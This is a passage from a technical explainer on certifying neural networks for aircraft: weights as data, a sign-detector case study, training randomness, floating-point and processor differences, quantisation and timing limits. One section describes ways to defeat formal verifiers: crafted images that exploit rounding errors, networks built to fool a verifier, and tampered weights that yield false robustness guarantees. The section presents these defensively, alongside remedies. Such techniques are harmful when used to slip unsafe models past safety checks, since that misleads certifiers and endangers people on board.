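One reply to these difficulties is that weights are data, not code. DO-178C already has a category, parameter data items, for files such as configuration tables and databases that change what a program does without changing its executable code. If the weights belong in this category, engineers can load them as data and verify the short program that does the arithmetic as they would any other software.

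This description is accurate. Aravantinos and Diehl also observe that training changes values in memory but does not change the code. However, *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems* points out that DO-178C then requires the applicant to verify all behaviour that results from the file's contents. This is practical for a small set of simple parameters, but the researchers consider it impossible for a large network.

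A reviewer can check a database of runway lengths one entry at a time against a published chart. Weights can't be checked this way, because there is no chart for them and a single weight is neither right nor wrong on its own. For example, the −3 in the warning network causes a fault because Near starts to respond at 2 km. If Near started at 1 km, the score would be positive at every distance below 5 km and the −3 would be harmless.

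The reply can even make approval harder. The objective that a parameter data file must be correct and complete applies at level D, while the objectives for low-level requirements start at level C. A level D applicant therefore has to examine the network's contents if they call it configuration data, but not if they call it a low-level requirement. This is consistent with the purpose of level D, which is to check what the software does rather than how it does it, though it may look like a loophole.

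### The airport-sign detector

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel tested their approach on the sign detector. They considered three uses of the same network, which differ only in what happens after it finds a sign.

| Use of the detector | Level | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reads signs aloud to the pilot | D | Objectives met by testing and review, with some argued rather than carried out |
| Warns the pilot and brakes if necessary | C | Objectives met with a second network and a monitor |
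| Steers an aircraft that taxis by itself | B or A | Left to future work |

For the level D version, the team generated about 1,000 images of signs at four airports with the flight simulator FlightGear and selected 500 for its dataset, using 55% for training, 15% for validation and 30% for testing. The team also took about 50 real images from cockpit videos on YouTube. A detection counted as correct if the network got the sign type right and its box overlapped enough with the true one. Other tests covered abnormal conditions, such as poor light and objects with text that were not signs. The network exceeded 99% on the combined test images.

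This score is weaker evidence than it looks. The network at first did worse on the test images than on the validation images, so the team examined the failures, corrected errors in the data, added images and retrained it until it passed. That is sensible engineering, but the test images had by then influenced the design and were no longer an independent check. The sample is also small. Even a perfect score on 200 fresh images would only show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1.5%. And although the researchers call their measure precision, it is the share of signs that the network found, so a false detection in an image that also contains a real sign would not lower it.

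The team lists eleven development and verification objectives for level D. It met most of them by peer review of the requirements and training data and by tests based on the requirements. It did not carry out three: defining a software architecture, loading the code into the target computer, and testing compatibility with that computer. The researchers argue that these pose no special problem for networks. However, their tests ran on a PC, so they could not reveal any differences in rounding or timing on an aircraft computer.

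Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, in *Runway Sign Classifier*, then upgraded the detector to level C. They added a second network with a different structure. They trained it on images from another simulator, X-Plane, and used a different programming language and a different developer. A monitor compares the two outputs. It passes on a result only if both networks report the same type of sign and their boxes overlap enough, measured as

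overlap = area common to both boxes ÷ total area that the boxes cover together

The researchers argue that each network needs only level D for the whole system to reach level C, because a mistake by one network should cause a disagreement.

They examined 23 additional objectives. They report that they met 14 directly, covered 4 by testing the network model instead of the final code, and justified 5 by the two-network design. Their detailed table gives the design as the reason for only four:

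- identifying low-level requirements that do not follow from the high-level ones
- tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones
- covering the low-level requirements with tests
- running every statement

The remaining objective concerns how parts of the code exchange data and control. According to the table, ordinary analysis would be enough for this objective, but the team left it out. So the objectives that needed a substitute in the design are the ones that opacity affects. The second network gave the researchers a reason to do without reading the first, which remained just as hard to read.

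The strength of that reason depends on how often both networks make the same mistake. If each gives a wrong answer for one image in a hundred, and their errors are independent, both are wrong for one in ten thousand. If the second network is wrong on a tenth of the images that the first gets wrong, both are wrong for one in a thousand. Using separate simulators and developers makes shared mistakes less likely, but does not establish how rare they are.

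The monitor is also rather tolerant. Two boxes of equal size pass even if one is shifted sideways by half its width, which gives an overlap of 0.33. The team set the minimum overlap at 0.32 so that the system would give an output more than 95% of the time. A safety argument would also have to state how wrong a position can be before it endangers the aircraft.

The approach does not extend to the self-taxiing version, whose failure could put an aircraft on an occupied runway. At levels B and A, the coverage measures, which provide little information about networks, become stricter still. For Function A, the results suggest that a detector used as an aid alongside radar could follow the level C route, but it would need a second network with its own training data and hardware. The results do not yet offer a route for a detector that is an autopilot's only source of detections.

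### Overarching Properties

The sign-detector team kept the DO-178C objectives and found substitutes for those it could not meet. The Overarching Properties replace the list of objectives with three general claims about a product. NASA and the FAA are considering them as an alternative for software that existing standards do not suit:

- **Intent:** the requirements correctly and completely express what the people concerned want the product to do.
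- **Correctness:** the product meets those requirements in all the conditions that one can foresee.
- **Innocuity:** anything in the product that the requirements do not call for causes no unacceptable harm.

The applicant must argue for each property from premises and support every premise with evidence, because the properties do not prescribe activities. Paul and colleagues, an FAA-funded team at General Electric, wrote such arguments for neural networks in a 2023 report. Their argument for Intent has four premises: the requirements cover all the stakeholders' constraints, engineers can verify the requirements, the training data contain no malicious or incorrect examples, and the design deals with abnormal inputs. Their premises for Correctness include that the test data represent the foreseeable conditions and that the network component meets its requirements on those data.

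Innocuity was the hardest to argue. Engineers would normally find the parts of the software that no requirement calls for and show that they are harmless, but nobody can reliably identify such parts in a network. The team therefore argues from effects, on the premises that a safety assessment has found every way the component could fail dangerously and that a requirement guards against each one. If both are true, no part of the network can cause unacceptable harm. For Function A, the assessment would list a missed aircraft, a false detection and a wrong position, and engineers would not need to know which weights could produce them.

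The team first applied this to a level D battery monitor for a flight recorder's backup power supply. Level D does not require a review of low-level requirements, and the team regarded a network's training data as roughly equivalent to these. It therefore dropped the premise that the data are free of malicious or incorrect examples. Dmitriev and his co-authors, also working at level D, counted training data among the high-level requirements and reviewed them. Whether the data must be reviewed at level D therefore depends on whether they are treated as high-level or low-level requirements under DO-178C.

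In July 2026 the team published a more demanding case. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical level A system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. A network calculates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from a camera image reduced to 8 by 16 pixels. The network has only about 2,300 weights and constants, but the team still treats it as a black box in its argument.

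The researchers had to change the Innocuity argument for the level A case. Even a well-trained network will sometimes give a wrong output for a normal image that was not in its training data. The researchers call this acceptable behaviour for a network, but at level A its effects can be catastrophic. The component cannot detect the error because it has no other information about where the aircraft is. The researchers therefore allowed requirements on downstream equipment to count as protection. Their design has three cameras, each with its own network, and a flight management system that signals a failure if all three results disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

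This would not catch a mistake that all three share. The study's network had an error four to six times larger on night images than on morning, afternoon or overcast images. If all three cameras feed copies of the same network, the copies may make similar errors at night and agree on a wrong position. The dissimilar networks in the sign detector were meant to prevent this, although its monitor had the less critical task.

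The argument also depends on a complete list of failures. Paul and colleagues concede in a footnote that completeness is hard to prove "for non-deterministic systems operating in real-world environments". But their own network is frozen, and the difficulty comes from the endless variety of scenes in front of the camera. A list of effects, such as no output or a wrong output, is easier to complete than a list of causes, but the protection against each effect must then work whatever the cause.

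The two reports show how to organise a case for certifying a network, but leave much of the evidence for future applicants to supply. In 2026 the researchers still listed these questions as open: how to quantify a network's failure probability, how to define an abnormal image, and how to test whether a dataset is representative. The reports are research and do not set FAA policy.

### Random seeds and repeated training

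Training involves real randomness, and even the order of the examples affects the result. Suppose a weight starts at 0. One example pulls it towards 1 and another towards 3, and each training step covers a fifth of the remaining distance. If the example with target 1 comes first, the weight moves to 0.2 and then to 0.76. In the opposite order, it moves to 0.6 and then 0.68. Over millions of steps, such differences can produce quite different networks.

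How much two weight files differ is a poor guide to how differently the networks behave. Swapping Far and Near in the warning network changes the file but none of the outputs. Changing only the −3 to −2 removes the dangerous failure to warn below half a kilometre.

Freezing one network ends this randomness. The test results then apply to that network's weight file, and the aircraft must carry an exact copy. The file's safety does not depend on whether a second training run would reproduce it.

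Variation between training runs matters in three other situations. If engineers correct a mistake in the data and retrain, the new network may fail on images that the old one handled, even if both score 99%, so the old test results do not apply to it. If they train twenty networks from different seeds and choose the one with the best test score, that score is partly luck, and they need fresh test images to confirm it. If an investigator wants to know whether some faulty training images caused a failure in service, retraining without them gives a clear answer only if nothing else changes.

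Aravantinos and Diehl describe the records that this requires. Together with the training data and the structure of the network, a "learning configuration" should determine the trained network uniquely. It includes:

- the loss function
- the step size, the maximum number of steps and other training settings
- the random seeds
- the versions of the software and hardware used for training

They add that engineers arrive at a network by trial and error, and that the history of changes is often the only explanation for its final form. For the sign detector, the recorded settings include batches of 13 images, at most 30 epochs and a step size of 0.001. In the level C study, the team also put its image collections under version control so that it could identify each version exactly. Even with complete records, rounding differences can make two training runs diverge unless the software and hardware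 fix the order of the calculations.

### Learning in flight

A network that keeps learning in flight drifts away from the version engineers tested. Suppose the warning network is released with a weight of −2 instead of −3 and warns correctly at every distance below 5 km. In service, a learning program adjusts the weight to reduce false alarms, and after some months the weight reaches −3. The pilot now gets no warning at 300 metres, although every test before release was valid and the code has not changed.

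Current proposals avoid this problem by excluding systems that learn in service. AVSI's *Final Report AFE 87* (2020), from a joint project by Airbus, Boeing, Saab, the FAA, NASA and others, concluded that the first uses in commercial aviation would be limited to systems trained during development that do not learn in service. Dmitriev and his colleagues make the same restriction, and a 2024 NASA report on evidence for learned components focused on static networks trained offline. According to The Air Current, the first version of ARP6983/ED-324, the standard that EUROCAE and the engineering society SAE are preparing, will cover only frozen models trained on examples with known answers.

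Engineers can still improve a network under the exclusion by collecting data in flight, training a new network on the ground, testing it, and releasing it as a new version. When a fighter's opponents change their missiles and tactics, the time needed to repeat the verification limits how quickly engineers can release an update. Function B, which ranks threats, would fly with outdated weights until they had verified the new ones.

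## Rounding errors and differences between processors

A frozen network repeats its output exactly if the computer does the same sums in the same order. On processors fast enough for camera images, the order may change between processor models and sometimes between runs. This changes the rounding, so the same weights and image can produce slightly different scores.

### Why the order of addition matters

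Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating-point format, a binary form of scientific notation. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. The gaps between neighbouring numbers grow with their size: just above 1 the gap is about 0.0000001, and near 100 million it is 8. After each operation, the processor rounds the result to the nearest number it can store. The order of the operations can therefore change the answer:

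(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

(1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 = 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 = 0

In the second line, the exact sum of 100,000,001 lies between two storable numbers, 100,000,000 and 100,000,008. The processor rounds it down, so the 1 disappears. Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition is not associative, which means that grouping the terms differently can change the total. Each of the two calculations still gives the same answer every time.

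Networks rarely add numbers of such different sizes, so their rounding errors are usually tiny, but they matter when two scores are nearly equal. *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) gives examples from a network that recognises clothing. For one picture, two Intel processors and an AMD processor all gave the label "shirt", with a confidence of 0.98742348 on Intel and 0.98742346 on AMD. For another picture, found by a deliberate search, the Intel processors gave "shirt" with a confidence of 0.50000011 and the AMD processor gave "coat" with 0.49999996.

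*Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) describes the same pattern in medical images, where a numerical difference is harmless when the top-scoring answer is far ahead and becomes visible when it changes which answer scores highest. If rounding can shift each score by at most ε, a lead of more than 2ε is safe, because the top score can fall by at most ε and the runner-up's can rise by at most ε.

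### What changes the order or the rounding

Parallel addition is the most common cause of these differences. Suppose a program adds 100,000,000, 3, −100,000,000 and 3. Adding them one after another in 32-bit arithmetic gives 3, because 100,000,003 is rounded to 100,000,000 and the first 3 is lost. A processor that keeps two running totals adds the first number to the third and the second to the fourth, which gives 0 and 6, and then combines them into 6. The order of addition depends on how many numbers a processor can add at once and how many cores share the work. On graphics processors (GPUs), which have thousands of small cores, it also depends on the size of the blocks of work and how they are scheduled, according to *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026).

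Atomic operations can make the order of addition depend on timing. An atomic addition lets each core add its partial result to a shared total without interference from the others. No result gets lost, unlike in the race condition described earlier, but the cores add their results in the order they finish. If the cores instead store their partial results in a list and the program adds up the list at the end, the order stays the same from run to run.

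Software libraries also offer several algorithms for the same operation. Most of the computation in image networks is convolution, which slides a small grid of weights across the image. Some algorithms compute a convolution directly, while others first transform the image and the weights to save multiplications, and the two kinds round at different points.

Some compiler options let the compiler reorder sums or use fused multiply-add, an instruction that computes a × b + c with one rounding instead of two. For example, suppose a decimal computer that keeps three significant digits calculates 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51. With separate instructions, it rounds the product, 1.5129, to 1.51 and gets 0. With the fused instruction, it gets 0.0029. If a program warns the pilot whenever this result is above zero, it gives a warning only with the fused instruction.

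| Cause | Two runs on one machine | Two different machines |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel addition in a fixed pattern | Same result | Can differ |
| Atomic additions | Can differ | Can differ |
| Algorithm chosen by a speed test at start-up | Can differ after a restart | Can differ |
| Compiler options and fused multiply-add | Same result | Can differ |

Two machines can give different outputs for the same input and both be deterministic, as long as each repeats its own output exactly. A test on a laboratory PC then predicts the aircraft computer's output only approximately, but running the test once on the aircraft computer shows what it will output every time for the same input. Variation between runs on one machine is a bigger problem, because even a test on the aircraft computer may give a different result when repeated. Such a machine is not deterministic unless the order of additions and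 the choice of algorithm count as inputs.

### Measured differences

Schlögl and colleagues ran several image networks on 75 combinations of processor, core count and memory, using the same version of TensorFlow, a common machine-learning framework. The same network, given the same image, produced up to 26 different outputs.

Of the 75 platforms, 64 used only ordinary processors (CPUs). Together, these 64 produced between 3 and 16 different outputs, depending on the network, but each platform gave the same output on every run. The outputs differed according to how many additions the processor could do in parallel. The number of cores also affected the output; Intel's Ice Lake and Skylake processors gave different outputs with two cores each but the same output with four.

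The other 11 platforms used GPUs, and 39 of their 99 results varied between runs. Before the first inference, TensorFlow timed each available convolution algorithm once and chose the fastest. Other traffic on the computer could change which one was fastest. One GPU produced four different outputs in 33 runs on the same image. The researchers found no sign that race conditions changed the order of additions, so all the variation came from the choice of algorithm.

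The label rarely changed for natural images, so a test of overall accuracy would not reveal these differences. The number of different outputs measures how common deviations are, not how dangerous they are. The study used cloud and desktop hardware, not flight computers, and other software might behave differently.

Language models are more exposed to rounding differences because each token they choose becomes part of the next input. According to *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026), small deviations compound, so even a short question can produce different outputs on different systems. *Ekka* (2026) examined 70 reported issues in software that runs language models and attributed about 19% to numerical precision alone, with no error in the program's logic.

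### From the training computer to the aircraft

Engineers train a network on one kind of computer and fly it on another. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes this move. It is a joint project of EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops a camera system for detecting other aircraft. The report estimates that a detector processing six 12-megapixel images per second from one camera can need about 10 trillion operations per second. CPUs with certification evidence are too slow for this. GPUs are fast enough, but their manufacturers keep much of the design secret. Daedalean therefore prefers field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can configure themselves.

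On its way to such a chip, a model goes through several changes:

1. **Removal of training functions.** The exported model no longer needs the parts that calculate changes to the weights. Some layers also behave differently in training and in inference, so the tool must switch them to the right mode.
2. **Format conversion.** The training software exports the network to a neutral file format such as ONNX, and the aircraft's tools translate it into their own operations.
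3. **Operator fusion and tuning.** A compiler merges neighbouring operations so that the chip does not have to store the results in between. It also chooses an implementation of each operation to suit the chip.
4. **Quantisation.** Engineers replace floating-point numbers with integers, often of only 8 bits, because the chip handles them faster or supports nothing else.

Format conversion can cause much larger errors than rounding does. Two tools may treat the edges of an image differently, attach different meanings to a setting, or encode the input differently. A detector trained on images with colour channels in red-green-blue order would perform badly if the aircraft supplied them in blue-green-red order. *Scalpel* (2025), a study of deep-learning software for cars, found that mismatched parameters after conversion led to inconsistent results and to outputs that were not valid numbers.

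Quantisation changes the model on purpose. Cima and colleagues give the formula

Q(x) = round(x / s) − z

where x is the original number, s the step between neighbouring values and z a correction that shifts the zero point. Suppose all weights lie between −1 and 1, and engineers use 8 bits and no shift. The step is then 2/255, or about 0.0078. A weight of 0.5 becomes the integer 64, which stands for 0.502, and a weight of 0.003 becomes zero. If engineers do this after training, the earlier test results may no longer hold. They can instead simulate the rounding during training, so that the network adapts to it before the tests.

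How closely must the converted model match the original? Cima and colleagues list three possible conditions, from strongest to weakest:

- The two models give identical outputs for every input.
- Their outputs differ by less than a stated amount ε for every input.
- They agree on average, or with a high probability, over the inputs expected in operation.

The strongest condition guarantees that every property shown for the original also holds for the copy. Cima and colleagues think it probably can't be met, because rounding alone can violate it. They suggest obtaining the evidence directly on the aircraft computer instead. The statistical guarantees about a network's performance on new data depend on the type of model, the dataset and the measured error, and usually not on how training found the weights. Engineers can therefore run the dataset through the converted model on the aircraft computer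 and base the guarantee on the error measured there.

Tests to repeat on the target include those for accuracy, execution time and memory use. Engineers should also compare the target's errors with those of the original network, because an unexpected difference may mean that the network was converted incorrectly. Testing on the target is slow because an aircraft computer is built to process live images rather than large datasets. At six images per second, a million images would take 46 hours.

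### Proofs that ignore rounding

Formal verification can prove that no small change to an image alters a network's output. Many of these proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the program running on the aircraft rounds its numbers. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that this difference can invalidate a proof.

Researchers used a verifier called MIPVerify to test networks that recognise handwritten digits and small photographs. They adjusted the brightness of an image until the verifier only just accepted it as safe, then found the permitted change that brought the network closest to a wrong answer. From there, they made random changes of about 0.0000002 to the pixels until rounding errors made the network give a wrong answer. They found such images for all five CPU and GPU implementations they tested, but had to search separately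 for each because the implementations round differently.

An attacker who can supply the network has more options. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues built networks whose actual robustness differed from what the verifier calculated. The research institute BIFOLD reports on inputs crafted so that the same network labels them differently depending only on which mathematics library it uses.

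Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a verifier with a formal proof of correctness. For three normally trained networks that nobody had tampered with, Murray found false guarantees only for changes of roughly 0.00000004 to 0.000002, measured as a distance between images with pixel values from 0 to 1. Users would want guarantees for distances of 0.14 to 0.3, and at those distances a search among ordinary 8-bit images found no false guarantee for any test image.

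Murray then altered the digit network by adding a million to the output of every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracting its effect in the next layer. This makes almost no difference in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers magnify the rounding errors about a million times. The verifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those approvals were false. An engineer would not have noticed the problem from the verifier's results or from the accuracy, which fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%.

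The remedy is to include rounding in the proof. The verifier calculates how far rounding could move the scores and approves an image only if

lead − largest effect of rounding > largest effect of the change in the image

This stricter check approves fewer images. With extra measurements made before release, the share of the digit network's test images that were both correctly classified and approved fell from 95.40% to 95.31%. For a harder set of photographs, it fell from 35.95% to 27.52%. Murray does not yet cover fused operations or special-purpose hardware, so an applicant who uses either would need further analysis to apply the proof to the aircraft.

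### Controls and their costs

The simplest control is to fix the algorithm and the order of the sums before release. TensorFlow has an option to use the first available convolution algorithm instead of testing which is fastest. This stops the speed test from causing variation between runs, but GPUs that support different algorithms can still produce different results. According to Cima and colleagues, developers can choose the algorithms when they build the software, but the program is then limited to one hardware configuration and a few arrangements of the data.

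Engineers can also avoid using the framework in flight. ACETONE, a code generator by De Albuquerque Silva, Pagetti and colleagues, turns the description of a trained network into sequential C code. A reviewer can see the order of the additions in the loops, and the same compiled program repeats that order every time it runs on the same processor. Engineers must still set the compiler not to reorder operations and decide whether to allow fused multiply-add.

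Sequential code is slow. A single core performing 2 billion operations per second would take 5,000 seconds to do the 10 trillion operations that the camera detector needs each second. Sequential code therefore suits small networks, such as the runway-alignment network, which has 2,300 weights. Larger networks need parallel hardware, which can also be deterministic if it always combines the partial sums in the same pattern.

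Integer arithmetic removes the problem at its source. Integer addition is exact as long as the total stays in range, so the order doesn't matter. In fixed-point arithmetic, a program stores a number x as the integer

round(x × 2ᶠ)

where f is the number of binary digits after the point. With f = 13, the number 0.3 becomes 2,458, which stands for about 0.30005. Multiplication doubles the number of digits after the point, so the program has to round the result back. It loses less accuracy if it adds up all the products first and rounds only the total.

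Devices that use integer arithmetic can still produce different results, because they may round differently. If a result of 2.5 has to become an integer, one device may round it to 2 and another to 3. An engineer's post, *Why can 2 times 3 sometimes equal 7 with Android's Neural Network* (2021), reports such differences between phones. The design must specify the rounding rule as well as the number format.

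An exact accumulator keeps floating-point inputs but adds them in a fixed-point register wide enough to avoid rounding during the sum. It makes the total independent of the order, at the price of more circuitry. Geyer, Freitag and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Mathematically Robust Operations for Certified Neural Networks Inference*, compared this with other methods at Airbus. They looked for the fewest digits at which a network gave the same top answer as the 32-bit original on every test image. From the circuitry that each method needs, they estimated how many images per second a large FPGA could process. These are their results for ResNet18, a widely used image network:

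| Arithmetic | Binary digits after the point | Images per second, general logic only | Images per second, with built-in arithmetic blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed point, one rounding per total | 13 | 434 | 1,106 |
| Floating point, ordinary addition | 13 | 156 | 243 |
| Floating point, exact accumulator | 11 | 155 | 144 |

Fixed point is at best about four and a half times as fast as ordinary floating point and seven times as fast as the exact accumulator. These estimates assume that arithmetic units can fill most of the chip, but a complete design would also need memory and control circuits. The perfect agreement applies only to the images tested. Geyer and colleagues tried to calculate a limit on the error for all inputs, but the limit grew with each layer and became too large to be useful for a network as deep as ResNet18.

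They also tested ready-made 8-bit versions. The 8-bit ResNet18 gave the same top answer as the original for 85.8% of images, but an 8-bit digit-recognition network matched its original for only 54.7%. Such a poor result on a simple task may be due to a problem with that particular model. Either way, engineers can't assume that a quantised network behaves like the one they trained.

The last option is to accept small differences. Conventional flight software also uses floating-point numbers, and DO-178C includes floating-point arithmetic among the points to check in a source code review. A test can therefore require a result within a tolerance instead of a bit-exact one, meaning one that is identical in every binary digit. For Function A, the aircraft detector, the test might require that:

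- a marked position differs from the laboratory result by less than 0.1 pixel
- each score differs by less than 0.0001
- the label is the same whenever the leading score is ahead by more than 0.0002

Engineers must base the tolerance on what the aircraft can safely accept. If they set it slightly above the largest difference they measured, a conversion error could pass as rounding. Using a tolerance takes little computing time, but engineers must justify each number and set a rule for near-ties.

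### How serious rounding is for Functions A and B

For Function A, rounding is a minor problem. Suppose it makes one decision per image, its scores are spread evenly between −1 and 1 with the threshold at zero, and rounding can shift a score by 0.0000001. Then one decision in ten million is close enough to the threshold for rounding to matter. At 20 images per second, this happens about once every 139 hours. At the same rate, a detector that is wrong on 1% of images makes 720 mistakes every hour. Rounding would affect only a single image, whose score was already close to the threshold, and tracking software can bridge a one-image gap.

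The estimate depends on the number format. Rounding in 16-bit floating-point arithmetic is about 8,000 times coarser, which would raise the rate to about one close decision per minute. A faulty conversion or poor quantisation could do even more harm, so Function A's accuracy tests have to run on the aircraft computer.

An attacker could hardly exploit 32-bit rounding through the camera, because the images in Jia and Rinard's attack depend on pixel changes of 0.0000002, far smaller than an 8-bit camera's brightness step of 0.004. Altered weights, as in Murray's experiment, are a more realistic danger, and engineers can look for them by checking for unusually large numbers inside the network.

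Function B, which ranks threats and recommends a response, is more sensitive to rounding differences. If "turn left" and "turn right" have almost the same score, a difference in the eighth digit can reverse the advice. Either turn may be acceptable, but advice that alternates between them is not. The software can keep its current recommendation until another scores higher by a clear margin, such as 0.01. This prevents rapid switching, though rounding can still affect exactly when the advice changes.

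If a backup computer runs Function B on a different type of processor, rounding differences can lead the two computers to give different advice when two options are nearly tied. A comparator that requires identical advice can mistake this for a hardware failure. If the fighter and a wingman each calculate who turns which way, they may choose incompatible turns. It is safer for one computer to decide and send its decision to the others.

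Rounding also complicates accident investigation. Once the pilot follows a recommendation, the aircraft's path changes and so do all later inputs. A replay on another processor could diverge from the actual flight the first time two recommendations score almost equally. Investigators therefore need the recorded inputs, the stored state, and the same processor type and software versions.

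## Variable execution time

Avionics engineers often call software "deterministic" when they mean that its results always arrive on time. EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022), which covers chips with several processors (cores), defines a deterministic outcome as one that is predictable and occurs "in a specific period of time with repeatability". The agency's definition for machine learning covers only inputs and outputs, not timing.

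Bounded timing and identical outputs are independent properties. Suppose a detector always finds the same aircraft in the same image, but takes 30 milliseconds on one run and 90 on the next. It is deterministic in the strict sense, but it can miss a 50-millisecond deadline. A program that always returns a random number within one millisecond meets that deadline every time, even though its output varies.

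### Worst-case execution time

The worst-case execution time is the longest time a program can take on its target hardware. Engineers can estimate it by running the program many times and adding a margin to the longest run, but they may never trigger the slowest case. A static analysis tool calculates an upper limit from the machine code and a model of the processor. This limit is safe if the model is right, though it is usually higher than any measured time. The tool's makers also need to know how the processor works inside.

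A plain feed-forward network, in which data pass through each layer once, suits both methods. It does the same number of multiplications whether the image shows ten aircraft or none, unless the program skips multiplications by zero. This makes its execution time easier to analyse than that of many conventional programs, such as a route planner that searches longer when there are more obstacles.

Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026), in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, calculated upper limits on the execution time of every layer of an image network based on the well-known GoogLeNet design. The limits totalled 29 billion processor cycles, 83% of them from two layers. These limits apply to a different processor from the one the team used for its measurements, because the analysis tool did not support that chip. On the measured chip, one core took about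 2.4 billion cycles. At a billion cycles per second, that would be 2.4 seconds per image, far too slow for Function A, the aircraft detector, at 20 images per second. One small layer took about twice as long in one of ten runs as in the other nine, which shows that a short series of measurements can easily miss a slow case.

The steps after the network can also take a variable amount of time. A detector usually proposes several overlapping boxes for the same aircraft, and a conventional program compares them in pairs to remove duplicates. Ten boxes make 45 pairs, but 1,000 boxes make 499,500. Engineers can limit this time by capping the number of boxes, but must then decide which ones to drop.

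### Deadlines for language-model output

A language model runs the whole network again for each token, so its total time depends on the length of the reply:

total time = time to read the question + number of tokens × time per token

Suppose Function C, the language model, has two seconds to draft an order to a wingman. It takes 0.3 seconds to process the question, then usually 25 milliseconds to generate each token, but up to 35 milliseconds when other programs are busy.

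| Length of reply | Usual time | Worst-case time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 tokens | 0.60 s | 0.72 s |
| 48 tokens | 1.50 s | 1.98 s |
| 68 tokens | 2.00 s | 2.68 s |
| 100 tokens | 2.80 s | 3.80 s |

An engineer who used the usual time would allow 68 tokens, but only 48 are safe. The length of the question and earlier conversation also needs a limit, because longer text takes longer to process and usually increases the time per token. Models that write out their reasoning before answering use part of the token allowance on text the pilot may never see.

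If the model always chooses the most probable token, the same question produces a reply of the same length on the same system, but that length is still unknown until the model runs. Cima and colleagues similarly warn that a recurrent network, which feeds results back into the next step, may not suit a hard time limit if its number of outputs varies.

A hard limit on reply length guarantees the timing but can cut off part of an order. If the model drafts "Wingman two, attack the northern site, but only after I confirm" and the limit cuts off everything after "site", the order loses its condition. The software should therefore discard any reply that reaches the limit without an end token. A fixed form with fields for the recipient, action and heading is safer still, because the software can check that every field is filled in. If the form never needs more than 12 tokens, the order is ready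 within 0.72 seconds.

### Interference between cores

Cores on the same chip usually share the main memory, the memory bus and often a cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. When two cores request data at once, one may have to wait. Suppose Function A takes 40 milliseconds per image when it runs alone, including 16 milliseconds waiting for memory. If a map program on another core doubles that wait, the total rises to 56 milliseconds and Function A misses its 50-millisecond deadline, even though its code, weights and input image are the same.

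Other cores may be able to remove data from a core's private cache. Khelassi, Suchert and colleagues (2026) analysed the Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap four-core computer, in *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms*. They assumed in their model of its chip that everything in a private cache must also be in the shared one, so when another core pushes data out of the shared cache, the data disappear from the private cache too. They also found that multiplying matrices of very uneven shape, which is common in language models, causes many more accesses to the shared cache.

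In *DO-178 continues to adapt to emerging digital technologies* (Military Embedded Systems, 2021), Richard Jaenicke of Green Hills Software called interference the biggest challenge for DO-178C certification and said, "This is not a problem that you can test your way out of." His company sells an operating system that reduces interference, but the point is sound, because testers cannot reproduce every way requests from several cores might coincide.

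When Aït-Aïssa and colleagues ran their network on all four cores of a Texas Instruments chip, the input layer took 3.4 times as long as on one core. The whole network still ran 8% faster because this layer is such a small part of it. The team did not study interference in detail and assumed engineers would add a margin for it.

Tests outside aviation found larger effects:

- In *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?* (2026), a network that had to finish 1,000 times per second shared a core with four busy programs and missed 19,935 of 20,000 deadlines. Giving it real-time priority, so that the operating system runs it first, fixed the problem. Another network took 89 microseconds when it ran 1,000 times per second but 228 when it ran only 400 times, because the core slowed down under the lighter load. A test at full load would have missed the slower case.
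- *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems* (2026) describes tests on a small computer for embedded AI, the Jetson Orin Nano. With other programs putting pressure on its memory, one of five runs on the ordinary processor fell into a consistently slow mode.

An average or percentile execution time does not establish the worst case. *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026) proposes, as one of two acceptance conditions, that 99% of results arrive within 100 milliseconds at ten results per second. By itself, this condition allows up to 360 late results per hour.

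### The guidance on multicore processors and hardware

AMC 20-193 applies to chips with two or more active cores if any of their software, or the hardware itself, is at level A, B or C. The FAA issued its counterpart, *Use of Multi-Core Processors*, in January 2024. The European version asks applicants to:

- find the interference channels, meaning the shared resources through which one program can disturb another, and verify the protection against them
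- show at levels A and B that the programs together do not demand more of the shared resources than the chip can supply
- show that every program works correctly and finishes in time when all of them run together in the final configuration
- detect and contain failures of the chip at levels A and B, if necessary with a "safety net" independent of it

Applicants can test programs separately if they have shown that the platform keeps each program within its own share of time and other resources. At level C they may skip the interference analysis if the safety assessment does not require such separation, but must then test all the programs together. The guidance also assumes that programs stay on the cores assigned at start-up. An applicant who wants to move them during flight has to justify it, for example by switching only between configurations approved in advance.

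EASA's *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* covers the chips themselves. It classes multicore and graphics processors as complex devices, which nobody can verify in every configuration. Applicants need access to the manufacturer's manuals and lists of known errors. They must also account for microcode, the low-level program inside a chip, if the manufacturer has not qualified it with the device. At levels A and B, they must show that unused functions cannot interfere with those in use. Neither document excludes neural networks, but both require information that makers of fast processors often keep secret.

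### Graphics processors

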